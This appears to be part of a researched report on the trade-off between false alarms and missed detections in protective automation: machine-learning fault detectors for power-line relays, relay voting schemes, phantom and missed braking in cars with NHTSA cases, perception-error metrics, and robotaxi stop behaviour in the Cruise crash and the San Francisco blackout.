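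The misses are less serious when counted by fault instead of by window. Logistic regression misses 2 percent of developed-fault windows but fails to detect only 0.23 percent of faults within 40 milliseconds, because it checks many windows in that time and needs only one positive to detect the fault. A miss at fault onset also matters less than it seems to, since the next window comes 2.5 milliseconds later. The boosted trees detect 95 percent of faults within 2.4 milliseconds, the neural network within 3.0 and logistic regression within 14. These delays exclude the time for computing, communication and opening the breaker.

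A worse weakness of logistic regression is that it loses faults it has already detected. In 11.1 percent of the faults it detected, its output returned to "healthy" while the fault persisted, compared with 0.3 percent or less for the other two learned detectors. In the worst cases, it missed a fault continuously for nearly half a second. These lapses would hardly matter if the breaker had opened at the first positive window, but they would matter a great deal in a relay that waits for confirmation.

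### False alarms after the fault has cleared

The false alarms, by contrast, look worse when counted by episode. The boosted trees are wrong about only 0.138 percent of post-clearing windows, but the published rates imply about 160 of these windows per episode, and 11.3 percent of episodes contain at least one false alarm. If errors were independent, about 20 percent of episodes would contain one. The actual share is lower because errors in overlapping windows tend to cluster, averaging about two per affected episode.

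All four detectors raised most of their false alarms after the fault rather than before it. Oelhaf and colleagues suspect that leftover disturbances in the current and voltage were the cause. This is a bad time for a false trip, because the grid may have just lost a line.

The detectors in this experiment didn't operate any breakers, so the 11 to 17 percent are false alarms and not false trips. Engineers can also buy most of them off with a stricter budget:

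| Budget (share of healthy windows) | Boosted trees: fault windows missed | Boosted trees: episodes with a false alarm after clearing | Neural network: fault windows missed | Neural network: episodes with a false alarm after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007% | 11.3% | 0.008% | 12.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.195% | 1.6% | 0.039% | 2.1% |
| 0.001% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

With a false-alarm budget of 0.01 percent, the neural network misses a fifth as many fault windows as the boosted trees, but with a budget of 0.001 percent it misses twice as many. The last row is uncertain because at most three false alarms in the validation data determined each threshold, but it is still true that no detector is best at every budget.

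The 0.1 percent limit on false alarms was also looser than the boosted trees needed. At the threshold where their two error rates are about equal, they miss 0.031 percent of fault windows and give a false alarm after clearing in 4.7 percent of episodes. Using the full limit caught another 0.024 percent of fault windows but more than doubled the number of episodes with a false alarm after clearing.

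### What the simulated faults leave untested

The biggest limit on the results is that every episode in the data contains a fault. Real grids also produce many events that only resemble faults. Switching on a transformer, for example, briefly draws a large, distorted surge of current. A relay must not trip during this surge, but the data has no examples of it. The boosted trees and logistic regression might do badly on such events because their inputs include sudden changes between samples and high-frequency energy, which ordinary switching also produces. Oelhaf and colleagues say that this needs separate testing.

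The data also contain very little normal operation. All 9,022 episodes together last two and a half hours, including the faults themselves. The boosted trees gave a false alarm before the fault in one episode (0.011 percent). One false alarm in under two and a half hours is a far higher rate than one false trip per line in 50 years, but a single event in a simulation can't be extrapolated, and a complete relay would have further checks. Even a perfect result on this data couldn't show that a detector trips falsely as rarely as the relays it would replace, because at 400 decisions a second, one false trip in 50 years is one in about 630 billion decisions.

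The study simulated ideal measurements, perfectly synchronized across all eight locations. It also left out the waveform distortion that can occur when a large fault saturates a real current sensor. Fault resistance went up to 10 ohms, and all three learned detectors missed the most faults in the highest quarter of that range. A fault through a tree can have a much higher resistance, so the miss rates on such faults could be considerably higher.

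The study also does not show that the learned detectors beat a conventional relay. Oelhaf and colleagues included the unbalance rule as a deliberately limited reference, and real line protection combines several kinds of measurement. The rule misses 98.6 percent of the developed-fault windows when all three phases fail together, because such a fault leaves the current balanced.

### Waiting for a second opinion

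The boosted trees' false alarms after a fault clears last about two windows per affected episode on average, so a rule that opens the breaker only after four positive windows in a row would probably remove many of them. The rule would also delay every correct trip by at least 7.5 milliseconds. The delay could be much longer for a detector whose output flickers during a fault, as logistic regression's does, and some faults might never produce four positive windows in a row. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest testing such rules but haven't done so.

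Engineers can also install more than one relay on a line. For illustration, suppose that each relay misses 1 percent of the faults on its line and trips falsely for 2 percent of the faults elsewhere, and that the relays' errors are independent.

If either of two relays can open the breaker, a fault goes undetected only when both miss it, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 0.01 percent. But either relay can now cause a false trip, so false trips nearly double. If both relays must agree, the effect reverses: false trips fall to 0.04 percent and misses nearly double. The usual compromise is three relays, of which any two can open the breaker. Such a group makes an error when exactly two relays are wrong or when all three are. For an error probability p that comes to

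3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 1 percent, the group misses 0.03 percent of faults, and when p is 2 percent, it trips falsely 0.12 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 2% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Three relays, any two can trip | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Two out of three is the only arrangement here that reduces both errors, though for each error one of the two-relay arrangements does better.

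Many lines already use a kind of vote between the relays at their two ends. In a permissive scheme, a relay that detects a fault possibly beyond the far end of its line trips only if the far relay sends a signal that it detects the fault too. In a blocking scheme, it trips unless the far relay sends a signal to hold back. The difference comes out when the communication channel fails, because a permissive scheme then misses some faults on the line, and a blocking scheme trips for some faults beyond it. Schweitzer and colleagues, who work for a relay manufacturer, estimate that the blocking scheme fails to clear one fault in 470 on time and the permissive one fails for one in 390. The blocking scheme pays for this with a false trip every 21 years instead of every 43. (The two schemes in the comparison also use different channels, and the blocking scheme's is the less reliable.)

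They made similar estimates for redundant relays by adding up the failure rates of all the parts:

| Permissive schemes on one line | Faults not cleared on time | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One scheme with a simpler backup relay | 1 in 390 | every 43 years |
| Two schemes, either can trip | 1 in 6,000 | every 37 years |
| Two out of three, sharing nothing | 1 in 6,300 | every 1,100 years |
| Two out of three, two of them sharing batteries, channel and sensors | 1 in 680 | every 98 years |
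| Two out of three, with mistakes common to all three | 1 in 850 | every 510 years |

Some of the failure rates behind these numbers come from field records and others from the engineers' judgment, so the estimates are better for comparing designs than for predicting what a line will do. The 43-year estimate agrees reasonably well, though, with the 50 years that NERC's counts imply.

Adding a third scheme barely reduces missed trips. With two schemes in place, almost all missed trips come from breakers that receive the signal but fail to interrupt the current, which no arrangement of relays can prevent. A third scheme reduces false trips about thirtyfold if it has its own battery, channel and sensors. Relays, engineering and wiring cost about $50,000 for a voting arrangement, compared with $37,000 for two schemes and $21,000 for one, assuming the expensive shared equipment already exists.

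The last row of the table, in which all three relays have the same wrong setting, matters most for learned detectors. The relays then fail together, so voting does not help. In the invented example, if a tenth of each relay's misses came from a cause shared by all three, the group would miss 0.12 percent of faults instead of 0.03 percent. Three copies of one neural network, or three networks trained on the same simulated faults, would probably share far more than a tenth of their mistakes. Even the three different kinds of model that Oelhaf and colleagues tested had the most trouble with the same high-resistance faults.

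The grid operator for most of Texas advises against protecting a line with two identical relay systems, because the same flaw could make both fail. Schweitzer and colleagues reply that different manufacturers often buy the same components, and that most shared failures come from errors in settings and design, which careful review and testing would catch. They also recommend that relays in a two-out-of-three vote be equally sensitive to high-resistance faults. If only one of the three can detect such a fault, the other two outvote it and the line stays connected.

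## Cars: braking for nothing and failing to brake

A car that brakes automatically has little more time to respond than a relay does, but it usually has a driver, who can press the accelerator to cancel a needless stop or brake when the software fails to. Much of the public evidence about both mistakes comes from these drivers' reports.

### From a detection to the brakes

Cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply new data several times a second. In each batch of data, or frame, a neural network picks out objects and gives each a position and a confidence score, and the software drops those that score below a threshold. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and estimates its speed. A planner predicts where the tracked objects will go and chooses a path and speed for the car, and a controller works the brakes.

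The tracker removes some errors and prolongs others. Suppose a car processes ten frames a second and its tracker accepts an object only after three detections in a row. A patch of glare that looks like a vehicle for two frames never reaches the planner. But a real pedestrian also has to be detected in three consecutive frames, which delays acceptance by 0.2 seconds. A car traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph) covers 6 meters in that time. Because the tracker keeps an accepted object through several missed frames, it also makes a phantom last longer once accepted.

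A car's response to a phantom object in its lane depends on which function controls the brakes. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, brakes early and fairly gently. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard, but only when a collision is imminent. Under the cost rule, AEB needs a higher threshold because its response is more disruptive, but waiting for more certainty leaves the car less distance to stop.

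A common trigger for an alarm is the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) mentions 1.5 seconds as a threshold from earlier studies. Suppose a car needs 0.3 seconds to start braking and can then slow by 10 meters per second every second (written 10 m/s²), about the limit on a dry road. At 15 meters per second, the alarm goes off 22.5 meters before a stationary obstacle, and the car can stop in time by braking at 6.3 m/s². At 30 meters per second, the alarm goes off 45 meters before the obstacle. Stopping in time would take 12.5 m/s², so the car hits the obstacle at about 13 meters per second (30 mph). A threshold of two seconds would avoid that collision, but the alarm would also go off more often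 for a slow vehicle that is about to turn off the road.

Yan and colleagues use the moment when a crash becomes unavoidable to decide which alarms were right. They replay recorded trips, so the movements of the other vehicles are known, and calculate at each moment whether any braking or steering could still prevent a collision. An alarm should come no later than the last moment when the collision could still be prevented. On a trip without a collision, any alarm counts as false. This definition needs no expert judgment, but it treats a sensible warning before a near miss as a mistake. Yan and colleagues accept this because they see no objective way to define a near miss. They compared three alarm rules on simulated trips. The rule that assumes other drivers will do the worst thing possible caught the most crashes. The most accurate rule assumes that the others hold their course while the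 car itself takes evasive action.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

In late 2021, US drivers began to complain that their Teslas braked on the highway for no reason, a problem that became known as phantom braking. NHTSA had 314 complaints by February 16, 2022, when it opened an investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on June 29, 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing summary, counts about 25,900 reported incidents after removing duplicates, nearly all of them from Tesla's own records.

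In a typical report, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead in its lane. Many incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions.

All of these incidents involved cruise control, including the versions Tesla sells as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The agency treats AEB as a separate system, which runs in these cars whether or not cruise control is on and gives audible and visual warnings when it brakes.

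The absence of collisions is fairly strong evidence that a single incident was unlikely to cause a crash. If each of the 25,900 incidents independently had the same chance of leading to a recorded crash, that chance was below about one in 8,600, with 95 percent confidence. The records are unlikely to omit many rear-end crashes, because a driver who was hit from behind has more reason to complain than one who was only startled. They could omit a crash farther back in traffic, because the Tesla's driver might never hear of it.

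The investigation does not give a false-positive rate. There was one report for every 27 cars, but a driver who complained once may have had the problem every week, and the closing summary doesn't include the distance the cars had traveled on cruise control.

Reports of unexpected braking have nearly stopped, falling from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and these may well have helped. But NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with public events, such as a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. Some of the decline could therefore come from drivers who got used to the problem, found complaining pointless or sold their cars.

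The agency closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard to drivers. It said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect and that it may act again. The decision covers two model years, not later cars. Software that brakes less readily for a shadow might also brake less readily for a stalled truck, and the closing summary has no figures on whether the updates had this effect.

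The cause is uncertain too. Some of the behavior in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras together to cameras alone. The switch could explain braking for shadows, which a camera can mistake for objects and a radar doesn't detect. But radar also gives false alarms, for example from metal plates in the road.

### Emergency braking with nothing in the way

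In September 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE23017) of false activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the 2018 and 2019 Volkswagen Atlas. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports possible false activations in 264 vehicles, including two crashes and eight incidents with an alleged injury. Volkswagen suggested some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many customers said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or had told them such braking was normal.

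The 2019 cars had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 cars were about average. In December 2024 the agency moved the 2019 cars to an engineering analysis, which Carrier Management says is required before the agency can demand a recall. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), a copy of the file on CarComplaints, lists the case as pending, with no recall.

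Honda is the subject of two such investigations. The larger one includes the Accord and the CR-V, and Carrier Management's figures for it date from April 2024. The smaller one covers the Insight and the Passport, and NHTSA opened it under the same title as the Volkswagen case.

| Cars and function under investigation | Cars | Reports | Crashes | Injury incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, cruise control | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
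| Volkswagen Atlas, AEB | 156,376 | 264 | 2 | 8 |
| Honda Accord, CR-V and others, AEB | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, AEB | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 |

(The crashes and injuries in the last row come from drivers' complaints, and the agency has not necessarily confirmed any of the numbers.)

Reports are much rarer for AEB, at one for every 592 Volkswagens, but a larger share of them involve a crash. People probably don't report mild events to a regulator, so the crash share overstates the danger of an average false activation. In an investigation of Cruise's driverless taxis, for example, the agency found ten crashes in 7,632 reports of hard braking, according to Automotive Report's *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of General Motors’ Cruise*.

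Even so, a false AEB activation should be more dangerous than a false slowdown on cruise control. If the driver behind brakes just as the car ahead does but starts 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. If a Tesla on cruise control loses 15 mph, or 6.7 meters per second, the gap shrinks by 10 meters. If an AEB system brings a car from 30 meters per second to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 45 meters, which is more than the 30 meters between the cars when the driver behind is following by one second.

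### When the car doesn't brake

Drivers notice every time the car brakes for nothing, but they notice a failure to brake only when they have to brake themselves or the car hits something. Complaints therefore can't show which error is more common.

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets owners use a phone to move a parked car a short distance, usually to fetch it across a parking lot. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) closes an investigation of about 2.6 million cars with this feature. The agency counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, in millions of sessions. There were no injuries. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighboring cars and short posts.

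Two of the crashes happened in snowy parking lots, where snow covered some or all of the forward-facing cameras. The car's software for detecting blocked cameras missed the blockage, so the car drove on and hit a parked vehicle. This kind of miss is worse than missing a single obstacle because the car can't detect anything in that direction. The user should have been the backup, but in both cases didn't stop the car even though the phone displayed the obstructed picture. Tesla has since sent out updates meant to make the software miss fewer blockages, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because the crashes were few and minor.

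Engineers' efforts to avoid false alarms contributed to the best-known fatal miss. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

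The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The engineers added this delay, which they called action suppression, because the software raised false alarms and they didn't want the car to make violent maneuvers for nothing. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car was going 39 mph when it hit her.

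Without the delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 26 mph, by a rough estimate. This assumes that the car was traveling at about 43 mph and began braking 0.3 seconds after the software recognized the emergency, slowing at 7 m/s². She might still have died, but pedestrians are far more likely to survive at the lower speed.

The Safety Board put most of the blame on the operator, who was looking at a phone, and also criticized Uber's safety management. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The delay applied to every emergency, real or false, so its safety depended on an operator who was ready to brake within a second. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

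### How the US tests for false braking

Almost every new car in the US already has AEB. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have now met a voluntary promise to install it in nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. A 2024 federal rule, FMVSS 127, would add minimum standards for how well it works. Under the current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must, among other things, avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 80 km/h (50 mph) without any help from the driver, and AEB must operate at up to 145 km/h (90 mph).

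The rule also limits false activation. In two tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s², or 5.5 mph every second) to the peak deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce, so the system may slow the car a little but not brake hard. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 meters and 25 millimeters thick, like those that cover holes at roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles.

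These tests check two well-known triggers, and the test conditions exclude many others. The road must be dry and smooth, with no bridges or signs overhead. There can be no rain or fog, the car may not drive toward a low sun, and its sensors must be clean. A car could pass both tests and still brake for the shadows that Tesla drivers complained about.

A track test also can't measure how often rare false alarms occur. If a car crossed the plate 100 times without braking, that would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that it brakes on fewer than 3 percent of crossings. No practical number of test runs would reveal a rate like the Atlas's, which was one report per 592 cars after years of driving.

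False activations matter more under the rule because manufacturers generally may not provide a control that switches AEB off. The system must also return to its default mode each time the car is started, with an exception for some off-road driving. The rule addresses the kind of failure seen in the two snowy parking lots by requiring AEB to check continuously for malfunctions, including obstructed sensors, and warn the driver.

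The requirement to avoid collisions conflicts with the limit on false activations, especially at high speed. With the same delay and braking as before, a car at 50 mph must start responding to a stopped vehicle from 31 meters away, or 1.4 seconds before impact. At 90 mph, it must start from 93 meters away, or 2.3 seconds before impact. At that distance, more of the objects it responds to will turn out to be harmless.

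In November 2024 the agency made small corrections to the rule and rejected other requested changes (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the litigation and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration left manufacturers unsure whether, and in what form, the rule would take effect.

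The current rule requires large manufacturers to comply from September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing this to September 1, 2031. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that the technology has progressed less than expected and that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, called the delay unnecessary and hard to understand while the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

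### Scoring an error by the braking it causes

Engineers usually compare detectors by precision and recall on recorded drives. These measures count harmless errors the same as dangerous ones. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each error.

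Let v be the car's speed, u the object's speed in the same direction, R the distance between them, and t the delay before the brakes respond. During the delay the gap shrinks by (v − u)t, and whatever is left is the room for braking. Slowing from v to u at a constant rate a uses up (v − u)²/2a of the gap. Setting the two equal gives the braking needed to avoid a collision:

a = (v − u)² / (2[R − (v − u)t])

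Suppose the software reports a stationary object 100 meters ahead of a car going 30 meters per second, and the delay is 0.3 seconds. The car travels 9 meters during the delay, leaving 91 meters to stop, so the required deceleration a is 900/182, or about 4.9 m/s². That is about half of what the brakes can do on a dry road.

If the object is a phantom, the harm depends on how long it lasts. Kaul and colleagues calculate the braking for every frame in which the phantom exists, average it and multiply by the duration:

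speed lost = duration of the phantom × average braking

They call this false speed reduction. If the phantom at 100 meters lasts half a second, the car loses about 2.5 meters per second. After 1.5 seconds it has lost 7.4 meters per second, or 17 mph, within the range Tesla drivers reported.

When the detector misses a real object, what matters is the worst moment. The score, maximum deceleration rate, is the highest braking that avoiding the object would have required at any time during the miss:

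peak braking = the largest a in any frame of the miss

For an object at constant speed, *a* comes from the same formula as before. If the object at 100 meters is a real stalled car, the score depends on how close the approaching car gets before its detector finds the stalled one.

| Distance at which the detector finds the stalled car | Peak braking needed |
|---|---|
| 150 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 100 m | 4.9 m/s² |
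| 75 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 54 m | 10 m/s², the assumed limit of the brakes |

At 30 meters per second, the car covers the distance from 100 meters to 54 in about a second and a half.

The calculation for a miss also allows for an object that is speeding up or slowing down. If its acceleration is c (negative when it brakes), the closing speed after the delay is w = v − u − ct and the remaining gap is G = R − (v − u)t + ½ct². Kaul and colleagues solve their equations numerically, but they rearrange to

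a = w²/(2G) − c

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second and its detector misses a car 20 meters ahead that is traveling at 25. If the car ahead holds its speed, the rear car needs to brake at only 0.7 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the car ahead is braking at 4 m/s², the rear car needs to brake at about 5 m/s².

### What most errors cost

Kaul and colleagues applied these scores to three perception systems on two public datasets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They call a phantom critical if it slows the car by at least 2.5 m/s, and a miss critical if it requires braking of at least 4 m/s². They report that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below these thresholds, but the counts in their results table give a different range, from 68 percent for the trucks that one system missed to over 99 percent for phantoms on Argoverse 2. The table below shows the results for cars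 on nuScenes.

| System | Phantom cars | Total speed lost to phantoms | Missed cars | Critical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s | 3,252 | 696 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s | 3,554 | 764 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s | 3,865 | 919 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but AB3DMOT's required a larger reduction in speed because they lasted longer or required harder braking. In one recording, an AB3DMOT phantom stayed about 20 meters ahead for 19 seconds. It never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but over that time the braking added up to a speed reduction of 7.2 m/s, nearly the car's whole speed.

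BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, had less than a tenth as many phantoms as AB3DMOT but 32 percent more critical misses. The table doesn't show which system is better, because Kaul and colleagues used a score threshold of 0.1 for all three. Each system calibrates its scores differently, so the same threshold may be strict for one and lenient for another. They say comparing the systems at equal recall would solve this, which is the same remedy as the fixed false-alarm budget for relays.

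The calculated speed losses can also be physically impossible. The worst phantom on nuScenes scored a loss of 200 meters per second (447 mph). The recorded car did not react to the phantom, so the calculation keeps adding braking past the point where a real car would have stopped. The score is therefore more useful for ranking phantoms than for predicting what passengers would experience.

A more serious limit is that the method has no information about lanes. It scores any object that could collide with the car within five seconds if both moved within set limits, including oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. About 90 percent of the critical misses of cars on nuScenes were off the car's path, typically more than 20 meters to the side. When Kaul and colleagues kept only the objects whose predicted path crosses the car's, the number of critical misses across all three systems fell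 from 2,946 to 47. This stricter filter can overlook collisions that a later turn would cause, so the real number is probably in between. The share of errors counted as critical depends heavily on the choice of filter.

In one recording, a system missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames and the braking score reached its maximum of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change, with a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², would also have avoided the collision if the next lane was free. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify that a car is safe.

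### Letting a planner judge the errors

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) run a planner twice instead of writing formulas for harm, once with the objects that were really there and once with the objects the detector reported. If the two plans are the same, the detector's errors made no difference.

Their planner is a neural network that learned from about 1.2 million recorded trajectories. For each quarter-second of the next four seconds, it gives a probability for every position the car might occupy. If P(x) is the probability of position x with the true objects and Q(x) the probability with the detected ones, the score is

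the sum over all times and positions of P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two plans match.

For example, a simplified planner might have only two options, keeping its speed or braking. On an empty road, it assigns a 90 percent probability to keeping its speed and 10 percent to braking. A phantom object directly ahead reverses these probabilities, and the score is 1.76. A phantom in a distant parking space changes them only to 88 and 12 percent, and the score is 0.002. Precision would count both phantoms as equal errors.

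When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the data, their planner-based score penalized the loss of close and fast ones most, although the planner had not been explicitly programmed to treat these as important. The penalty under the standard nuScenes score hardly changed with distance or speed. The researchers also showed people scenes in which the two scores ranked the errors differently, and people agreed with the planner-based score 79 percent of the time.

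The planner's score measures how much an error changes the plan, not how much harm it does. In the example with two options, suppose the detector misses a real pedestrian ahead. The correct plan is 10 percent keep going and 90 percent brake, but the miss changes it to 90 percent keep going and 10 percent brake. The score is 1.76, the same as for the phantom, although one error causes a needless stop and the other may kill someone. The formulas of Kaul and colleagues at least treat the two kinds of error separately. The score also depends on the planner, and a more cautious one would rank some errors differently.

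Neither method shows the consequences of an error, because the car in a recording can't respond as a simulated car can. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) puts pedestrians with realistic movements into CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Pedestrians in such simulators usually follow simple scripts, so a driving program can learn to predict that they will cross in a straight line. HABIT's pedestrians use 4,730 recorded human motions and may cross, start to cross and stop, or stay on the sidewalk.

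Ramesh and colleagues tested three driving programs that had few or no collisions on CARLA's standard benchmark. On the HABIT benchmark, the programs had up to 7.43 collisions per kilometer. They also braked unnecessarily in up to 33 percent of cases, a measure HABIT calls the false-positive braking rate. This rate helps identify programs that avoid collisions only by stopping for everyone.

These rates don't carry over to real streets. Each test scene contains 20 pedestrians who may walk into the road and ten more in the background, so dangerous encounters are far more frequent than on an ordinary drive. The definition of unnecessary braking is also debatable. Many careful drivers would slow down for someone who steps toward the road and then stops, but Yan and colleagues count an alarm at that moment as false because no crash followed.

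## Robots and driverless vehicles: when stopping does harm

Automatic braking is based on the assumption that a stopped car is safer than a moving one, and engineers assume the same of most machines. The condition a machine enters when it detects a possible problem is called its safe state. For a factory robot, this is usually a standstill with the motors off. A false alarm then interrupts production, but the designer can set a low threshold for stopping without endangering anyone.

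Some machines cannot safely stop right away. A ventilator that shuts down can kill the patient, so it has to sound an alarm and keep pumping air if it can. An aircraft in flight has to reach a runway first. For a car, the danger depends on where it stops. It is safe at the curb, but it can be hit from behind in a live lane, and it blocks traffic in the middle of an intersection. Where stopping is dangerous, a false alarm does harm directly, and a correct alarm can do harm by triggering the wrong response.

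The industry's term for a driverless car's safe state is a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the risk need not be minimal. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, planned for several kinds of stop. The investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators list five "degraded states", each with its own response:

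| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Fault in a safety system, still able to drive | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Degraded driving | Pulls over to the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and stops outside high-risk areas such as intersections |
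| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car with a more serious fault may end up stopped in a worse place, presumably because it can't be trusted to look for a better one. If the software reported state 5 by mistake, it would leave a working car standing in traffic.

### A robotaxi that pulled over with a person beneath it

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

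The car's collision detector correctly detected a collision, but the software had an inaccurate position for the woman and classified the impact as a side impact, which triggered a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it kept driving to find an acceptable place to stop. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

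A different alarm ended the maneuver. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software put the car into a degraded state, and it stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact without detecting that someone was underneath. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and suspects that Cruise's design was a reaction to public criticism of robotaxis blocking streets. The cost rule supports waiting. Suppose that blocking the lane for another minute costs $500, including the risk of a second crash, and that dragging a trapped person costs $10 million. Moving is cheaper only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 20,000. The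 chance was far higher than that, because the car had just hit something that its software classed as a possible person.

### Waiting for help in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but an uncertain car may request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small.

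According to Waymo's (2026) answers to California's regulator, requests began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates how many stops dark signals caused.

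*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the outage. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a bus or train by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes its records miss many more because staff were busy with the emergency, but it also says the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

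Each of these requests for help may have been sensible, but together they formed a line that caused the trouble. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 800 robotaxis each ask for help once per hour of driving, each request takes a minute, and 20 people answer them. About 13 of the 20 are busy at any moment, and the cars hardly wait. Now an outage makes every car ask after 12 minutes of driving. The staff can handle 20 requests a minute, so serving all 800 cars once takes 40 minutes. Each car spends 12 of those minutes driving, one getting help and 27 in line, so about 540 cars are waiting at any moment. This happens even though the cars' error rates haven't changed and each car asks for help only five times as often per hour of driving.

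When traffic signals went dark, Waymo's cars did roughly what Koopman recommends after a crash and stayed put until a person had looked. Crashes are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, so someone is normally free to answer within seconds. But hundreds of signals can go dark together, so a rule that sends doubtful cases to a human needs enough staff for the worst day.

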